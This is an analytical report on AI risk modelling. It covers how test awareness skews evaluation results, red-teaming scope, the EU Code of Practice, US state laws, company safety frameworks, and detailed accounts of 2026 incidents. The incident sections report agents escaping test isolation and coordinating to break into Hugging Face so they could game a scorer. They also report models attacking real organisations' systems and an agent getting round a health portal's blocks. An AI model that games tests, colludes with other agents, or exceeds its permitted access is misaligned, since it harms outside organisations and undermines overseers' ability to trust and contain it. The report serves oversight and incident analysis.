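A test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives an example from the evaluation company Apollo Research. When Apollo tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

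If a model can recognise tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour may be too low or too high. Suppose a model recognises a test in 60% of runs, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Testers will measure a rate of 4%, but the rate in real use will be 10% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. Now suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it recognises as tests, because it treats the consequences as unreal, and in 2% of the others. Testers will measure 6.8%, more than three times the rate in real use.

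A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. AISI cannot yet say when the agents in the July runs recognized that they were dealing with real people. In other company tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation when they were connected to the open internet. A model that treats a real target as simulated may do more damage than one that treats every user as a possible tester.

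Making a test environment convincing is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment and trying to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out a timeline of some of its research. More realistic environments should help, but a model may still recognise a test without saying so.

### From test rates to real rates

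Even if no model ever recognised a test, a failure rate from an invented situation would not be a rate in the world. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs to know how often each situation occurs:

real rate = Σ (share of real situations of type *i*) × (failure rate in type *i*)

A staged test estimates the failure rate in one situation, which researchers often choose because models fail in it. If one agent session in 100,000 resembled the Astra simulation, and agents completed an attack in 29.2% of those, a million sessions a day would produce about three attacks a day. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented and nobody knows the true one, so a 29.2% failure rate in the test could mean a negligible risk or a serious one. OpenAI's standard safeguards, which AISI had switched off, are designed to block such behaviour and should reduce the number of attacks.

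The simulated setting also affects the failure rate, because how often attacks are completed depends partly on how gullible the designers made the simulated reviewer. In the simulated attack that Punto Informatico describes, the reviewer was deceived and accepted the malicious code, but in the July runs a human maintainer refused it.

Counts of AI misbehaviour in real use have a different weakness, because they leave out the times people used AI without trouble. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which collected nearly 700 cases from outside the laboratory between October and March and found a fivefold increase over that period. Some of the increase may come from greater use or more reporting.

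Even 300 independent runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, and they don't show how a model would behave in other situations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that no model AISI had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour. The July runs, seven months later, used newer models and an open internet connection.

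Some failures develop only over long periods of work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. That would reveal failure paths no tester had thought of, but only after a real system had begun to follow them.

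### Has red-teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI companies have reduced red-teaming to a search for flaws in models. They say red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan, including its makers' assumptions. They want red teams to ask what an organisation did or didn't do that could lead to failure in real conditions.

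They propose red-teaming at two levels. The lower level tests the model, and the upper level covers the whole system through seven stages: idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what motivates the people behind the project, and how regulation and competition might affect it. In the payments case, asking these questions could reveal the rival's announcement and the regulator's lack of power before anyone had chosen a model to test.

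A review of the research literature gives their criticism some support. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which a cyber red team agrees on its scope and rules. Published research is an imperfect guide to what companies do privately, but selective publication alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

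Testing a model together with the software around it can reveal new failure paths. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. Combining them with a way of manipulating the AI agent produced an attack that worked about half the time. A team that tested only the model, or only the software, would probably have missed this attack.

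That example is still technical, but Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine incentives and management as well. They did not test whether their framework finds failures that narrower tests miss. They acknowledge that the framework needs cooperation across departments and tools that don't yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. Sinha and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that borrowing the structure of cybersecurity would hold the field back.

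AISI's July runs support the broader approach better than anything in the paper. A team that had red-teamed the evaluation as well as the models would have had reason to ask who had approved internet access, for which generation of models, and who would monitor the runs. This is easy to see in hindsight, and a real team might have focused on a different risk. But Bengio and colleagues say that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI, so few companies would have had such a team.

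Narrow tests have advantages that a broad review can't easily match. Other researchers can repeat them exactly, and developers can run the same test on an old model and a new one, as AISI did with Sol and Astra. The findings also tend to be specific enough to fix. An engineer can repair a software flaw and rerun the attack. A broad finding such as "commercial pressure weakens our testing" doesn't identify what to repair, and nobody can recreate last year's pressure to test next year's model.

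Organisational findings can still lead to specific fixes. After the July runs, AISI decided to require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and began adding monitoring that can block a running agent. Within two months, it also published a repeatable test for the failure that had surprised it.

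## What company frameworks and official rules ask scenarios to cover

Written rules increasingly determine which AI failures companies look for. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for finding and managing catastrophic risks. An EU code of practice requires signatories to write scenarios, and California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic AI risks. If these documents leave out political, economic and organisational causes, the scenarios companies write to comply with them probably will too.

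A document can also address such a cause outside its scenarios. In the payments case, a company could write a scenario that includes the rushed test as a step leading to the outage. Or it could promise, in its framework's chapter on management, two weeks of preparation for every test. The promise might prevent the accident, but a company that relies on it hasn't considered what would happen if it broke the promise.

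### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and following it is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

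Signatories have to go through these steps before they put such a model on the market.

1. *List possible risks.* The company considers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to infrastructure and the concentration of power.
2. *Examine each risk.* The company looks at the possible sources of the risk and at its nature, such as how fast it could develop. It then decides which risks are systemic.
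3. *Add four named risks.* Every signatory has to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.
4. *Write scenarios.* The company does this for every risk it has identified.
5. *Analyse and estimate.* The company tests the model, uses the scenarios to work out the paths to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

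The Code covers the duty to write scenarios in a single sentence. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify where a scenario should start or which kinds of cause it should include. A company could claim to comply after writing two pages about cyberattacks or fifty.

An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk. Of these, 24 are things a model can do or tends to do, such as hacking or resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 include the way a company releases the model, the level of human oversight, weak infrastructure security, and the number and motivation of possible attackers. In the payments case, the open network connection would count as weak security. The list doesn't include competition or commercial pressure, so it has no entry for the hurry that led to the open connection. The list is not exhaustive, so a company may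 add them, but nothing prompts it to. An analyst who uses STPA, by contrast, has to ask why a manager approved a test too early.

In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the Code's first draft, Hugging Face warned against an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". The final version asks companies to consider the software and computing resources around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. This extends the risk assessment to the product, but the Code covers the company's own management mainly in a separate commitment on responsibility and risk culture.

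The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Companies do this testing while they analyse a risk they have already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand that risk better. The testing could well reveal a new path to a cyberattack, but it is less likely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody had identified.

One rule may discourage companies from looking for new failure paths. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, but a model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different scenario for it. A company that thinks of a new failure path may therefore have to arrange an outside evaluation that a less imaginative company avoids. The incentive is probably weak for the most advanced models, because a model also fails to qualify if it scores noticeably higher than the earlier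 one on relevant tests.

Outsiders will find it hard to check what companies write, because the results of the risk modelling go to the EU's AI Office in a confidential report. Companies must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders can read in the Code what companies must consider, but they may never see a company's scenario about a rushed launch, however good it is.

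### Catastrophic risk in two state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

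- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The payments outage might qualify, because the agent carried out something like a cyberattack without supervision. Whether the damage reached $1 billion could depend on whether lost trade counts as loss of property.

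The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If AI models contributed to a hundred unconnected accidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die, but none of the accidents would meet the definition. The law is more open about causes, because a model only has to contribute materially to the disaster. A developer's scenario can therefore include commercial pressure and still fit the definition, though the definition doesn't require developers to include it.

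New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act largely into line with California's law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely.

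### How companies choose which risks to cover

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how leading developers decide what belongs in a framework. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group considers frameworks especially useful for risks with four features.

- *Marginal risk.* The model adds to the danger and is not just another way of doing what people can already do with, say, a search engine.
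- *Severity and scale.* The harm could be severe for many people, or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- *Credibility.* There is a credible path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- *Speed or irreversibility.* The harm could be instantaneous, or irreversible once it has started.

The word "or" means the last feature can include slow harms. Gradual disempowerment could qualify however long it took, because it would end in a situation that people could not reverse. However, the forum adds that the risks it describes typically lack adequate warning signs, which fits sudden harm better.

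The marginal risk test is harder to meet for slow or diffuse harms. People would lose influence through thousands of decisions by many organisations using many models, so each developer could truthfully say that its next model adds very little to the risk. The credibility test may also exclude these harms, because a path through markets and governments is hard to demonstrate in advance. The forum admits that developers have limited evidence for judging such paths and must avoid being too speculative.

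Small increases in risk can also build up unnoticed. If each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases, even though no comparison with the previous model showed an increase of more than 5%. The forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with a fixed starting point would reveal the increase, but the forum points out that a developer bound by a fixed standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

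A sudden harm with slow causes can pass all four tests, but the analysis can still miss those causes. The forum describes the central task of threat modelling as mapping paths "from frontier AI models to severe outcomes", which is close to the approach critics object to. Analysts can also start with a catastrophe and work backward, or run tabletop exercises. But they are looking for points where AI might help an adversary, which excludes causes such as a contractor's deadline.

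Some developers look for unfamiliar risks by studying how people use their models after release or by consulting experts from other fields. The forum suggests judging any risks they find by the same four features, so a company could discover a slow risk and still leave it out of its framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar criteria. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring measurability also puts structural causes at a disadvantage, since it is easier to count how often a model breaks into a test network than to measure whether a race is making managers careless. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet the criteria. Manipulation is one of the four risks for which the EU Code requires scenarios, but OpenAI deals with persuasion through other policies, so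 a risk's absence from one document does not prove that a company ignores it.

The other frameworks also organise risks around what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might work against human control. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to threat scenarios, but these are about attackers who use a model for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Working backward from the harm therefore doesn't guarantee a wider range of causes, because analysts can stop once they reach the attacker.

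### Causes and promises

The table separates structural causes that these documents treat as sources of risk from those they deal with through a promise or a condition.

| Cause | As a source or category of risk | As a promise or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | Not among the EU Code's 37 sources or the risk categories of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Anthropic has commitments related to competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may adjust their measures to what others do |
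| Commercial pressure | Not among them either | The EU Code suggests a minimum time for testing models |
| Failures inside the developer or its contractors | The EU Code lists weak infrastructure security and the level of human oversight | Anthropic allows for outside review of its risk reports |
| State action | The EU Code lists attackers' number, capacity and motivation, without singling out states | The EU Code requires protection against non-state attackers and insiders, and any others a company expects |

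Company documents mention competition mostly as a reason to change safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says whether it adopts some measures may depend on what other organisations do.

A risk estimate that ignores such a condition can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% with its current safeguards and 10% with weaker ones, and there is a 30% chance that a rival's release will lead it to weaken them. The overall chance is

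0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

An estimate that assumed the safeguards would stay in place would be 1%. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which should limit the effect. But OpenAI has described a way competition could weaken its safeguards, and it could easily turn that into a scenario.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company treats competition as a problem it cannot solve alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would begin a failure path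 involving several companies, even if no model did anything wrong.

Promises about how to manage risk can work without a scenario. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Under the EU Code, teams testing a model need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. In the payments case, a minimum period in the contract could have prevented the wrong setting, even if nobody had described the race that caused the hurry.

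But the promised 20 days are only for designing, running and analysing tests of a model. If a different team sets up the network, it could still be rushed. A company would be more likely to notice this if it had traced the effects of the deadline through a scenario.

### Scores for finding unknown risks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores each framework on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

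The median score for risk identification was 16%. SaferAI looked for a commitment to find unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming, and most companies scored close to zero on this. These scores are stronger evidence for the criticism that frameworks omit structural causes than the fact that competition is missing from a list, because a company that searched well for unknown risks might discover those causes on its own.

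SaferAI calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 47% for risk identification and 54% overall. A company could therefore score much higher by adopting its rivals' best practices, though it would still fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

Companies often made no promises about management either. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. SaferAI points out that in other industries these roles help to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. A company that leaves commercial pressure out of its scenarios would depend on such roles to guard against it.

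The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing. SaferAI did not assess how good the commitments were, and acknowledges that they may not reflect what companies do. A developer could run an open-ended search every month and still score zero if its framework didn't mention the searches. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too.

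### Open problems in risk identification

Ziosi and colleagues also found that many company frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover its surroundings less systematically. They list five unsolved problems in risk identification.

- Companies need a systematic way to consider how people deploy a model and interact with it.
- Existing techniques capture unknown risks, complex interactions and feedback poorly.
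- Databases of past incidents may over-represent events that attracted publicity, and cannot contain events that have never happened.
- Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how well they work in practice.
- Companies assess models early, but many harms appear only after others have built products on them.

Ziosi and colleagues classify the first of these as a failure to apply existing methods. Established risk management defines sources of risk broadly, and Ziosi and colleagues include unclear authority over decisions among their examples. An ordinary list of risk sources could therefore have included the confusion over who checks the network in the payments case. The difficulty with feedback is more serious because solving it requires better methods as well as more careful use of existing ones.

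They also found that nobody has a standard way to list everything an AI product depends on, which creates blind spots where one organisation's work meets another's. For example, a developer that examined only its own model and staff could follow its framework perfectly without learning that the contractor's cloud supplier leaves network connections open by default.

### Who should look for structural causes?

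In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leads people to focus on the last step before the harm, such as the attacker or the faulty system, and overlook the conditions that made the harm likely. One of their examples is the railways before the First World War. Some historians think train timetables put pressure on governments to mobilise quickly, although the trains worked and nobody misused them.

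*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by who is responsible. Its categories are criminal weaponisation, state weaponisation, AI whose effects are bigger than its makers expected, AI whose effects are worse than they expected, wilful indifference to harm, and harm for which many people share responsibility. The EU's four named risks fit mainly into the categories for weapons and unexpected effects. The Code doesn't obviously prompt companies to consider scenarios in which a company knows about a harm but continues for profit, or in which many companies each contribute a little to a harm.

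Developers can reasonably reply that a company can test its own model, withhold it or add safeguards, but cannot control export policy, a rival's launch date or a regulator's powers. A framework filled with causes the company can't influence would be harder to enforce, because it would be unclear what the company must do when one of them got worse. Companies are also poor judges of some political questions. A developer writing a scenario about a weak regulator, for example, would have a financial interest in how much power it concluded the regulator needs. It makes sense for developers to model what they can measure and control, and for governments to model the rest.

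But that division gives developers more work than their published risk categories suggest. A developer can measure and control how many days a contractor has to set up a test, how often managers approve exceptions and how many checks are unfinished at launch. Nobody else has the records, so a government probably can't write the scenario about a developer's rushed launch if the developer doesn't. The reply is a good reason for developers to leave a trade war out of their scenarios, but they still have reason to cover how they would respond to one.

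Governments have done only part of the remaining work. Ziosi and colleagues mention scenarios from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that range from gradual AI adoption to global catastrophe. Like Shell's scenarios, these describe whole futures, so a developer would still have to work out what each one means for its own tests.

When the safety chapter of the EU's Code was published in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting said that AI Office staff faced constant urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in *Safety & Security Chapter*, its web version of the text, they asked for a foresight unit and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The proposed foresight unit would follow technical progress, so somebody else would still have to study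 competition and its effects on safety.

The AI Office can already pass on such work through the Code, which requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the office when they list possible risks. The office could write one scenario about a race to launch and send it to every signatory, and each company could add its own schedules, contractors and safeguards. The office also receives reports from all signatories and could ask each one which contractors it uses. It could then see if one hurried team was setting up the tests for two rivals, who might not know they shared a contractor.

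## What the incidents of 2026 show

Real incidents are useful because their causes can be compared with scenarios published beforehand. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had run on machines with an open internet connection, which neither the company nor its contractor had noticed. The payments case looks much the same, but it came later, so it isn't evidence of foresight.

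Three cases have detailed records from the people involved. The records mostly show what the model did, which safeguard failed and what staff decided. They contain much less about commercial or political pressure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal package store.

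The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet | An internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
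| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and removes the shared login |
| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet through another unknown flaw | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
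| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing recorded |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |

The package store was itself a safeguard, because with it the agents did not need to contact public software libraries directly. But every agent used it, so its weaknesses let them reach one another as well as the internet, making it a common cause of both isolation failures.

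OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

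Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify agents that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because removing the answers from Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for going there.

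Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of that difference may reflect working time, because hard tasks keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI also found that the prototype had come to probe the surrounding infrastructure more often during one of its training runs, in which it was sometimes rewarded for doing so.

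People had several chances to stop the attack. The responders on 27 June knew that test agents were using the store as a message board, and another team had seen similar behaviour in May. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of this at the time. After the crash, engineers closed the route the agents had used. But the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a shared store to search, and they were back on the internet by the day after the restart.

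OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That alert might not have prevented the breach, because staff had received an alarm 14 days before it and let the run continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which more directly addresses the decision to continue.

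The report doesn't explain the advice of 27 June or the quick restart. OpenAI mentions no deadline, and the independent investigators had no mandate to look for one, so competition with other developers remains a guess, though an obvious one. A launch date is also a weaker explanation than it would be for a product, because the prototype was not heading for release.

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

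After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden flag in a fictional company's network. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic with its security tests.

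Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of anything.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- *Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
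- *Mythos 5* reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package.
- *An internal research model* broke into a company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the research model, which acted on false information from its developer and stopped when it learned the truth. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 falls in between, and Anthropic itself says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

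The organisational failure is easier to establish. Anthropic says that checking every possible connection before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The earliest incidents date to April, so these gaps lasted about three months. The word "misunderstanding" could refer to an ambiguous contract, a hurried set-up or a default setting that nobody questioned. Anthropic documents no deadline or cost-cutting, so blaming commercial pressure would be speculation.

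Six of the 141,006 runs had these failures, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including one of the six. If many of the other runs took place on machines that really were offline, the rate on connected machines must have been higher. Anthropic found the failures by rereading old records, not by running a new test or writing a scenario.

There is less evidence about other developers. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026. It gives no cause, and it calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April. If several developers did use one contractor's environment, a single wrong setting could expose outsiders to all their models. Anthropic's case was a smaller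 version of this problem, in which one misunderstanding affected three organisations.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and read internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

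The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs a timeline from these messages. The number of days between events is calculated from the timeline's dates, with 24 September as the day the breach became public in Australia.

| From | To | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
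| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded it internally, 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI's record | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | 29 at least |
| Email | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September | 5 |
| Portal offline | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, 19 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office informed | Public announcement, 24 September | 5 |

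OpenAI discovered the breach of the Australian government's health portal only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. The government had not noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The portal's age may explain its weak protection, but not why OpenAI took so long to notify anyone.

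OpenAI attributed that wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. The 29-day wait was risky because anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it. Anthropic notified two of its three affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents and was still trying to reach the third. But OpenAI had many more organisations to notify, and has informed more than 100 of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

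The government was also slow in places. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at the agency noticed it for about 36 hours. The agency later rated the incident as low impact. Staff in the responsible minister's office worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. An adviser suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

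These messages show political concern about how the breach would become public, but not that politics contributed to the breach, which had happened three months earlier. Early statements were more reassuring than the later record. In September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal". But the tabled papers include the failed attempt to get non-public data from the health institute.

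### Documented causes and inferred ones

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's behaviour | Agents cooperated to cheat a test and broke into an outside company | Models attacked real systems, mostly in the belief that these were simulated | An agent got around a refusal in order to finish its research |
| Failed safeguard | Isolation that depended on a shared package store | Machines that should have been offline | The portal's blocks, and detection on both sides |
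| Decision or omission by people | Staff let a run continue after an alarm and restarted tests within days of a compromise | Nobody checked that the machines were offline | OpenAI waited at least 29 days to notify the agency |
| Commercial or political condition | None documented for the attack | None documented | Concern about publicity, after the breach |

Commentators have gone beyond the documents in filling the bottom row, and they disagree about which of the other rows matters most. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also focuses on warnings that the company missed or did not act on. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), however, researchers say that better security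 controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both readings can be right, since a company can have poor procedures and a model that is hard to contain.

The evidence is somewhat better for the law as a political condition, though the law bears on disclosure more than on the attacks. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company acknowledged this in September, after a Reuters report (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.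 A US disclosure law might have revealed the wiki case sooner. Other developers could also have learned that agents were leaving messages for one another, if the authorities had passed the information on.

The evidence is weakest on what managers decided, because OpenAI wrote the main account of its own decisions. It limited the outside investigation to seven questions, mostly about the models. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators could not run the prototype themselves, and to read the enormous records they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They disclose these limits, and OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data.

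Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did much more thoroughly than what the staff did. Readers who count causes in the published record will find many about models and few about management, and could wrongly conclude that management mattered less. An investigation can have the same omission that critics see in scenarios, depending on who sets its scope.

None of the three cases was a catastrophe, and incidents that nobody discovered are missing from the record. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their incidents only because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look. The causes of a few contained breaches may also differ from those of a disaster. For instance, a breach that stops spreading because the agents' runs end cannot show how a company would cope with agents that keep running.

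### Had anyone imagined these events?

Parts of the 2026 incidents had appeared in print beforehand.

| Element | Earlier counterpart | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents outside human control attack real systems | RAND's Robot Insurgency game | The game starts after the agents are loose |
| Staff see a warning and let the agent continue | Mylius's loss scenario about a delayed shutdown | Mylius gives urgent research as a reason, while OpenAI gives none |
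| Copies of a model cooperate against their developer's wishes | *AI 2027* | In the story the copies have long-term aims of their own, while OpenAI's agents wanted to pass a test |
| Agents from separate tests find each other and work together to fool a scorer | None in these three works | |
| One misunderstanding with a contractor exposes several outsiders | None in these three works | |

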